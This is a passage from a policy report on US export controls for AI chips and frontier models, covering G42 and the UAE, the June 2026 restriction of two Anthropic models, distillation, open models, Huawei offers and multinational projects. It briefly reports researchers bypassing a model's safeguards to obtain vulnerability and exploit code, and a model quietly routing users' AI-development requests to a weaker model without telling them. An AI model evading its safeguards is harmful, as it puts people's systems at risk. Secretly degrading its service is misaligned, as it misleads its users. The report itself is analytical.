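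The security conditions are also largely secret. The Commerce Department conditioned the November 2025 approvals on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish them. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the bilateral agreements contained terms against diversion, but declined to give details. G42 says it runs the chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system it developed under BIS guidelines. Morgan Lewis describes such systems as covering physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects American officials to want similar systems from other companies in the region.

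It is unclear how these conditions apply to chips that G42 has bought since July, because G42 no longer needs a licence to which they could be attached. Its entry on the approved list sets no maximum number of chips and no security standard. BIS may have kept the earlier requirements in private agreements, and G42 has a strong incentive to observe them while its approval is temporary, but outsiders cannot check whether BIS did so or whether G42 is complying.

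BIS has at least prevented G42 from passing its licence exemption to others. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient of the chips and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot use the exemption to order servers and hand them to an unlisted Emirati company.

Ownership and control are divided on the campus. The Emirati company G42 builds Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. OpenAI therefore controls what the machines are used for, although they are in the UAE. G42 has more control over the clusters it runs for itself. It had three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in operation by November 2025, as well as a newer one in New York.

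### The April 2027 deadline

The July rule requires G42 and Core42 to apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

The rule does not define "US company", so G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American owners. A middle course would be to put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 says only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements.

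G42 must either become American within nine months or ask for a new approval, which the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, overstated the condition by writing that G42 would have to become American. However, under a note to the approved list, G42's permission expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the note means that even an American G42 would need BIS to act.

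EnterpriseAM suggests three possible motives for the clause. Washington may have wanted a way out if technology reached China, or something to trade in later negotiations over the Emirati investments. It may also want a share of the company, like the one it took in Intel. All three fit the text, but a deadline alone would serve the first two. The demand that the company become American makes most sense if someone in the administration wants ownership or legal control.

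American ownership could do serious harm to G42's business. One of the company's main products is "sovereign AI", computing power that it offers to governments and sensitive industries in the Middle East and Africa with the promise that they keep legal control over their data. American companies must hand over data to American law enforcement under a warrant, wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch.

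The threat is weaker than it looked when EnterpriseAM published its analysis on November 4. Under the rule BIS issued twelve days later, if G42 lost its status, it would need licences, but BIS would presume approval. It is uncertain how much this would help G42, because BIS had also presumed approval for most countries outside Group D:5 in 2023, and G42 still waited until November 2025 for a large approval of its own.

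Washington also has reasons not to carry out the threat. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and would lose money if its supply stopped. Emirati investors hold stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. BIS can stop future deliveries much more easily than it can recover chips already running in Abu Dhabi, so its influence is greatest before a large shipment. By April 2027 G42 may have had nine months to buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it.

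### Saudi Arabia and the general American offer

Saudi Arabia got the same number of chips in November 2025 but has not received the same status. The approval came the week Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, and Humain had publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. The two companies had made similar promises on the security issues that are publicly known.

The difference appeared in July 2026, when BIS reclassified the Emirates and left Saudi Arabia in the missile-concern group. Humain must still seek permission for more chips, which gives American officials a regular opportunity to ask for something. G42 faces one known deadline, which is an advantage for a developer that has to reserve chips, power and buildings long in advance, even if both companies eventually obtain the same hardware.

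Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template if Washington offers comparable treatment to other partners in the Gulf or elsewhere. It would be an unusual template because it is a list of names that one government negotiated over several years, during which it also helped the United States in a war. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a government could look up its national quota and an operator could read the standards for approval.

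The Trump administration's general offer is the American AI Exports Program, created by an executive order of July 23, 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a group of American companies assembles the chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications that a foreign customer needs, and proposes them to the Commerce Department as one product. The government's export lenders and diplomats can help the packages it selects. Selected packages must still comply with export controls, so the program can make a purchase cheaper or faster but does not guarantee a licence.

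A buyer of such a package would get a working AI system, but mainly as a customer. The models come with the hardware, and a country that wants to train its own models would have to negotiate for suitable clusters and the right to use them as it likes. The program is therefore closer to diffusion, in Carnegie's terms, than to full integration.

The program has had little visible effect in the Gulf, where bargaining between governments has so far done far more to decide what G42 and Humain may buy. The Emirati agreement of May 2025 predates the program. Washington and Riyadh signed their AI partnership in November 2025, after the program began, but it too was a direct agreement between governments. When the Commerce Department approved the 35,000 chips for each company, it cited those agreements and the administration's AI Action Plan. The July 2026 rule is likewise based on the bilateral framework.

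### What 35,000 chips can train

The November 2025 approvals were large enough for serious training. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is about what Epoch AI estimates that xAI used for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 give about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each processor at 16 bits, without the doubling for sparse calculations. If a developer puts all 35,000 into one cluster and achieves 40% of their rated speed, then:

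35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.43 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 165 days

The length of the run depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia sells the GB300 as a module that joins one general-purpose processor to two Blackwell AI processors. The Commerce Department called the GB300s "chips" without saying whether it meant the modules or the AI processors inside them. If it meant the modules, each company could receive 70,000 AI processors, and the run would take about 83 days. Most people in the industry count the AI processors, so 165 days is the safer figure.

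Training with 8-bit numbers would halve either figure, but a company that used half its chips to serve customers would need twice as long. Frontier training runs have probably grown since Grok 4.

Even the lower count is generous by the standards of other newcomers. The chips total about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the three-year quota for the whole country under the AI Diffusion Rule. Their 16-bit training speed equals that of about 88,000 H100s, compared with the 4,096 that India allotted to Sarvam. A competent developer with this cluster could have trained a model comparable to the best of 2025, perhaps half a year later. G42 has not been subject to any published limit since July 2026, so money and Nvidia's backlog of orders restrict it more than American law does.

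### Frontier developers or hosts?

The models that Gulf organisations have released are far more modest than this hardware would allow. In August 2023 a G42 subsidiary released Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, together with the American chip company Cerebras and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. A week later the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, though weaker than GPT-4. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of the 10²⁶ mark.

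Gulf developers later concentrated on efficiency and local needs. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, even though G42 had by then broken with Chinese hardware suppliers. Humain's chatbot uses ALLaM, an Arabic model with 34 billion parameters. Serving Arabic speakers, whom American developers had neglected, is a sensible aim for a newcomer but a different one from reaching the frontier.

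All of these models came out before the November 2025 approvals, so they show where the Gulf developers started but are weak evidence of what G42 could do with tens of thousands of GB300s. A fair test would be a model that G42 or MBZUAI trained from scratch on the new hardware, with a disclosed amount of compute.

G42's plans suggest that it will not take that test soon. It has described the campus as a source of computing capacity and low-latency inference (running models close to their users) for the wider region. Xiao presents AI services as a possible export industry for the Emirates. Such services could earn a great deal of money without any frontier training. G42 also said the November 2025 approval would speed up Stargate UAE, so OpenAI may use some of the chips that Washington licensed to an Emirati company.

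On paper, American policy towards G42 is integration, at least until April 2027, because G42 may buy enough chips for frontier training and use them for its own models. So far, though, G42 has mainly been a host and a service company. Talent may now limit it more than chips do, because a developer needs researchers who have trained very large models before, and most of them work for the American companies that G42 is building data centres for.

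If G42 does become a US company in more than name, the classification changes again, because the United States would have turned the new developer into one of its own companies. The Emirates would be left with a shareholding and very large electricity costs.

### The case for the Gulf agreements

Supporters mainly argue that the Emirates can provide power and permits faster than the United States. According to G42 (2026), David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the company a critical partner at Davos in January 2026 and stressed the value of trusted partners that have gigawatts of power and use American technology. G42 is an interested party, but its summary matches the administration's policy.

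Whether this helps the United States depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. If American sites lack power, the chips shipped to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have sat idle, and the world gains computing capacity that American companies largely control. If chips are scarcer, each GB300 in Abu Dhabi is one that a data centre in Texas doesn't get. BIS says the arrangement will not compromise construction in the United States. The Emirati promise of matching investment only partly supports that claim, because it supplies capital and buildings but no additional chips.

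Supporters also want to keep the Gulf from building on Chinese technology. Huawei could not have supplied a campus of this size in 2025 or 2026, so their case depends on early customers staying with American suppliers once Huawei can offer more. Because the Emirates had no other supplier for the campus in 2025, the United States could have asked for stricter terms then.

### Leakage, dependence and regime type

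Critics fear that the computing power could end up serving China, and Mattone reports the worry that G42 might rent it to Beijing. Some Trump administration officials also feared that chips or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit the Chinese military. Physical smuggling is probably the smaller part of this risk, because inspectors can count racks in a few large buildings more easily than they can trace servers through dozens of small traders, and by smuggling chips G42 would risk losing a huge supply for a modest profit.

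Remote use is harder to detect. If a Chinese developer remotely used one in twenty of G42's 35,000 GB300s, that would be 1,750 chips, nearly nine times the threshold in the November rule. An inspector in the building would notice nothing unusual, so BIS would have to rely on G42's customer records or on intelligence. The American companies on the campus face similar temptations, but BIS can subpoena their executives.

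The United States and the Emirates depend on each other. The Emirates now relies on American approval for the next generation of chips, as the April deadline shows. The United States has let its leading developers rely on Emirati capital and, if the campus grows as planned, on Emirati electricity. This gives Abu Dhabi influence that few other customers have. A president who found that G42 had broken its promises would have to consider how a cut-off would affect OpenAI's largest foreign cluster.

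The objection about regime type is that the Emirates is an absolute monarchy whose rulers could use AI to watch and control the people who live there. BIS named mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI when it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's July 2026 rule gives Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, access with no expiry date to advanced chips. It also lets them obtain, under a general exception, goods that the United States controls for crime-control reasons, a category that includes police equipment.

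Defenders of the chip sales can say that the United States already sells the Emirates advanced weapons, and that refusing chips would not make the Emirati government more liberal. They can add that American operators such as OpenAI and Microsoft may refuse abusive customers on the machines they run. That safeguard does not cover a cluster that an Emirati ministry buys and operates itself, and the July rule requires no licence for such purchases.

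## Restricting foreign access to finished models

The United States lets G42 buy enough chips to train a frontier model, but most countries and companies rely on models that American developers have already trained. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to two of the best models for eighteen days. Unlike the chip controls, the order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, so British hospitals and companies lost access too.

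### What a newcomer gains from a foreign model

A newcomer can use a foreign frontier model to write code, plan experiments and find errors, which lets a small team get more done. It can also train its own model on the frontier model's outputs (distillation). Or it can build its products and public services on the foreign model instead of developing its own, which saves a lot of money but makes it dependent on the supplier.

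A government can interfere with each of these uses, mostly by giving orders to the developer.

| What the newcomer does | What it needs | What a government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model for coding and research | An account | Require a licence for foreign users | The developer may not know who its users are |
| Trains its own model on the outputs | A very large number of answers | The same, and press developers to detect it | Nobody can take back answers already collected |
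| Relies on the model instead of building one | Access that lasts for years | Cut off access, or threaten to | Customers may build their own or buy elsewhere |
| Runs the model itself | The model's weights | Require a licence to export weights | Nobody can recall copied weights |

None of these measures works on an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

Developers also set their own limits. Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models in the June dispute, sent some requests about AI development to a less capable model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had planned not to tell users when this happened, but dropped the plan after complaints. Such a limit hinders American start-ups as much as foreign ones.

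Distillation is hard to stop because each query can look like ordinary use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, extracting its models' capabilities through systematic queries. Only the developer can see those queries, so its main defence is to find and close suspicious accounts. A licence requirement would add little against a company that opens accounts under false names.

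The government can still make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model on the answers it has collected. The November 2026 limit on rented chips restricts the computing power the company can use abroad for this training. Anthropic also promised in June to tell American officials about significant patterns of misuse. These could include distillation, although the published commitments do not mention it.

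### The control on model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the developer's consent. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 therefore restricted exports, under code 4E091, of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The control had no practical effect because the Trump administration never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed both the code and a foreign direct product rule for weights.

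The control would mainly have affected American developers that wanted to run closed models from data centres abroad. It would not have stopped a customer in Paris or Delhi from using a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It also would not have prevented theft of the weights. The control list no longer includes this entry for weights, but BIS has shown that it will restrict a particular model by writing to its developer.

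### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos 5 to find and patch software vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

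Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, News Times (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

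BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

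The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case they also obtained code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, did the same. If those tests are right, foreign attackers could already get everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model.

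The best defence of the order is that one successful bypass made others more likely, and that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments are the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre considers both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to dispute it.

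An earlier dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance may also have played a part. After that dispute, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials were apparently worried about powerful models in general, though the dispute may have made them quicker to act against Anthropic.

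### Is a model's answer an export?

Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Using these legal grounds against all foreigners is unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

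The more basic objection is that users receive only the model's answers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software, like rented computing, as outside its rules.

The Commerce Department could reply that distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to handing it over, but the Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how export rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a determined engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to extract something the provider never handed over.

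BIS could at least tie its November limit on rented computing to physical chips. Anthropic's customers received no physical item at all.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which made a court less likely to rule on the legal question. Kessler has since told Congress that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

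### What changed before the withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and returned worldwide the next day.

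By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered to give American officials expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

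These terms applied to the American developer. They asked nothing of foreign governments, but also gave them no assurance against another cut-off.

### Who got early or fuller access

Britain and India both had some privileged access before the order, but it did not protect users in either country on June 12. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had access for testing and helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that India had recently joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving cyber defenders its strongest models. Glasswing partners had to use Mythos 5 for defence.

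When access to Mythos 5 returned, it went first to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of Glasswing's domestic and international partners. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its new model only in the United States, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

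Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for such releases. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it, and officials help them choose "trusted partners" for early access. A foreign government that wants early access to the strongest models therefore has to persuade an American company and, in practice, American officials. This arrangement is narrower than the control strategy the Carnegie Endowment described, in which Britain and other close allies would belong to the inner club.

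### Did the cut-off lead states to build their own models?

Many European politicians responded by calling for European models. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be unplugged overnight. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and called for faster work on Dutch models, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. An Indian official said India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels.

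Such statements cost nothing, so spending is a better test. Most of the large programmes of that summer had begun before the order.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Under way before June 12? |
|---|---|---|
| EU package aimed at €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud and AI | June 3 | Yes |
| Canada's national AI strategy | June 4 | Yes |
| EU choice of the EUROPA consortium to build an open frontier model | June 19 | Yes, the competition opened in February |
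| Indian work on a plan for domestically controlled AI infrastructure | After June 12 | Partly, as the government already wanted a bigger AI budget |
| Canadian investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the developer Cohere | October 29 | Partly, as federal support began in 2024 |

The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) appeared a week after the cut-off, but the Commission had already asked for proposals on February 13, so the selection process did not begin as a response to the cut-off. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* presents India's infrastructure plan as a way to limit the effect of future restrictions. The plan is a direct response to the order, but it has no budget so far.

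Canada's investment in Cohere is the strongest evidence that the order changed a decision. The government had promised the company up to C$240 million in December 2024, less than a sixth of the new sum. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the October money is separate from the C$500 million technology fund in the June strategy, so it went beyond what Ottawa had announced for that fund before the cut-off. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was "not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else", according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

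However, the investment may have had other causes. A Canadian minister had promised in 2025 to make Cohere a national champion, and in April 2026 the company announced a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Carney was also trying to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States more generally. The order probably made the investment easier to justify, but Carney's reported statements don't show that it caused the investment or determined its size.

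Even this investment gives Canada only partial independence. Cohere must commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Canada can respond to a restriction on models by building its own because the United States still sells it chips. A country that needs a licence for chips is less likely to be able to do this.

European companies seem to have changed less than European politicians. Most still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty, according to Francesca Musiani, a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The interruption was also short, at eighteen days, and a longer or second one would better test whether customers will pay for independence.

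Some Europeans would rather bargain for access than build their own models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can develop models to compete with Mythos 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, would both build and bargain, and would have middle powers pool their influence over lithography, memory and energy. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its contracts. Europe would need a commitment from the American government and something to withhold if Washington broke it.

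## A newcomer's alternatives: open models, Chinese suppliers and joint projects

A government that bargains with Washington over chips or models can hold out for better terms if it has a reasonable outside option, the economists' term for the best result a party can get without a deal. Suppose American chips would be worth $10 billion to a country over their lifetime, and its next best choice $4 billion. The country should accept conditions that cost it up to $6 billion. If its next best choice were worth $8 billion, Washington could demand conditions that cost the country no more than $2 billion.

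The United States also has alternatives, because other buyers are waiting for Nvidia's chips. In 2026 the country therefore loses few sales when one customer walks away. But it may lose influence if that customer goes to Huawei, so a Chinese offer can give a newcomer some bargaining power with the United States even if the newcomer would rather not accept it.

### Building on open models

A developer that starts from an open-weight model skips the most expensive stage of training. It can then train the model on a new language or subject, change its behavior and connect it to local services. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and G42 built K2 Think on one of them.

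This takes surprisingly little compute. Suppose an Indonesian company takes an open model the size of Meituan's LongCat, which activates 48 billion parameters per token, and trains it further on 50 billion tokens of Indonesian text. At six operations per active parameter per token, the work comes to:

6 × 48 billion × 50 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

LongCat's original training took about 700 times as much computation as the Indonesian training. A cluster of 758 H100s, the most a Chinese company can rent without a licence, could do the Indonesian training in about 13 hours at 40% of its rated speed. Memory is the tighter constraint. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 320 H100s before the company processed any text. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need far less memory.

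Further training of this kind can make a model better at Indonesian or at tax law, but it seldom makes it much better at reasoning in general. A large improvement in reasoning requires a stronger starting model or large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of problems and is rewarded for correct answers. A country that downloads a model for free also needs chips to run it for its population. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of running a model grows with every user, unlike the cost of training it.

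Whether an open model is good enough depends on what a country wants from AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that only the United States and China are in a race that the first to arrive will win. Späth argues that other states can get all the AI they strategically need without training frontier models, because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. He says this holds only for now, since the leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models.

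Abecassis and colleagues are less confident. They note that open models can come with restrictive licences (Meta's Llama forbids most military uses) and predict that security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Licences are the smaller problem, because a government that badly needed a model could ignore them. The possible end of open releases is more serious, because a newcomer can keep the model it has downloaded but has no claim on the next one. If the best open models are Chinese, Chinese companies and Beijing will decide whether to release their successors.

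The value of this alternative also depends on the gap between the best systems and open or cheap ones, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a country loses little by refusing American terms. When it is large and progress is fast, the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict its best models, and a country with only open models has little bargaining power. The premium could shrink for financial reasons. Chatham House suggests that if investors lose patience with the cost of frontier AI, a fall in company valuations could shift attention towards cheaper, "good enough" open models.

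### What Chinese suppliers have offered

An open model still needs chips, and China is the only supplier of AI chips that might free a newcomer from American export controls, but it has exported very few so far. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 it had offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best chips.

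Huawei's bid to the Egyptian government was more attractive. The company proposed to build a training cloud with 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips and two smaller inference clusters with another 600 chips, all within 12 months. Together, the chips would provide as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Based on Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of the performance of Huawei's best chips, the training cloud would need nearly five years for a final training run like Kimi K3's, but it could adapt open models and train small ones.

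The bid nevertheless got Washington's attention. The State Department began assembling a rival consortium of Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping visited Cairo. In September, elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public evidence that the three companies had agreed to take part, or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. Xi's visit produced a joint declaration on cooperation in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and AI. At about the same time, Egyptian officials were discussing data centres with an American alliance of developers.

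Egypt also has a private route to American chips. Tanner, in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*, describes an agreement among three companies that includes the country's first sovereign AI data centre, which will run on Nvidia processors. If the government can get Nvidia chips through such a project, Huawei's offer may be more useful as a bargaining tool than as hardware.

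Huawei's main limit is production. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan for a full international expansion because it could not meet demand even in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that he also said Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, which he did not name. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times Egypt's order.

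A newcomer could instead rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company. Alibaba Cloud runs six data centres in Malaysia and opened the latest on November 19, 2026, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). But because Alibaba is a Chinese company, it needs an American licence for advanced chips even in Malaysia. A local developer that rents from it therefore avoids American controls only if the servers contain Chinese chips, which are scarce.

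Chinese companies also look for computing power in the same places as local developers. iG cites an October estimate by IFP that rented capacity abroad would supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026. Three quarters of the data centres involved were in Southeast Asia. IFP admits that this is hard to measure, and its estimate predates the November rule on rented chips. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese developers have been among Southeast Asian developers' main competitors for American chips.

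China so far treats most newcomers as customers. Huawei, with Beijing's backing, leads a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. The declaration with Egypt uses the language of partnership, but Huawei is not known to have offered anything that would let a foreign developer reach the frontier. Less is known about Beijing's conditions than about Washington's. China's best-documented export restrictions concern rare earths, which it withheld from American industry in 2025. A government that relied on Huawei would have to consider that China might one day withhold chips for similar reasons.

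### Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud

Malaysia has gone further than Egypt in playing the two suppliers against each other. Its 2026 budget set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $486 million) for a government cloud that would protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws. *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, in The Business Times, reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that in September 2026 the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for the project. Choosing it would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, and would have defied BIS's 2025 warning about Huawei's chips.

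On November 18, the day before the new American licence requirement took effect, Malaysia announced that the United States would support the same project with $50 million. American companies may take part, but Malaysia will decide on the design, procurement and operation. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that the infrastructure and data will stay in the country, under Malaysian law and custody. These terms are much looser than those the United States set for G42, though the project is also much smaller and the American contribution would cover only a tenth of it.

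The timing suggests that the Huawei option helped Malaysia get the offer, though Washington was already trying to deepen its technology ties in Southeast Asia and might have made it anyway. The option did not spare Malaysia the licence requirement. A week later, The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. Shares in YTL Power, a local data-centre company, fell by more than 10%. Huawei could plausibly supply one government cloud but could not replace Nvidia across the whole Malaysian industry, so Malaysia had little leverage beyond the government cloud.

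The project would not take Malaysia to the frontier even if the whole budget went on chips. It would buy some 12,000 at about $40,000 each, roughly the price of an H200 in a Chinese server in late 2025, and these would take about eight months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The budget also has to cover buildings, networks and staff, and the government wants a secure cloud more than a model of its own.

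Countries with stronger developers have not reached the frontier either. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would need almost two years for the same run. Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round would have paid for about two-thirds of a leading 2025 cluster, which Abecassis and colleagues price at $3 billion. They describe Mistral's models as "below but comparable to" the frontier at lower cost, and conclude that no single middle-sized economy can afford to keep up.

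### Pooling money, chips and researchers

The *Blueprint*, whose 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead proposes a joint project among what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. It does not name the members. Most of the capacity it lists is in the European Union, and its authors come mainly from European and Canadian institutions.

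The project would have a few core research sites, fewer than the number of member states, and would link data centres across borders for some of the training. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people and would receive rights to the models in return. Appointed managers would run the project under the member states' oversight, to avoid the slow consensus that has held back some international projects. Precedents include the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

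Their cost projections extend past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters.

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are for one run and one cluster, while a frontier developer needs several runs and many experiments a year. The training costs also leave out salaries. The paper describes the method as unreliable and cites higher forecasts, including one of $5–10 billion for a training run by 2026, from Anthropic's chief executive. The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would buy roughly one leading cluster at the 2028 price.

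The proposal looks better on computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had known clusters equal to 79,000 H100s, about 7% of the American total. If these had all worked together at 40% of their rated speed, they could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. That would have left no capacity for other users, but the EU plans to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. The *Blueprint* is therefore probably right that bridge powers could train a model close to the frontier of 2025. To stay close to the frontier, they would have to invest at a similar pace every year, as the *Blueprint* acknowledges.

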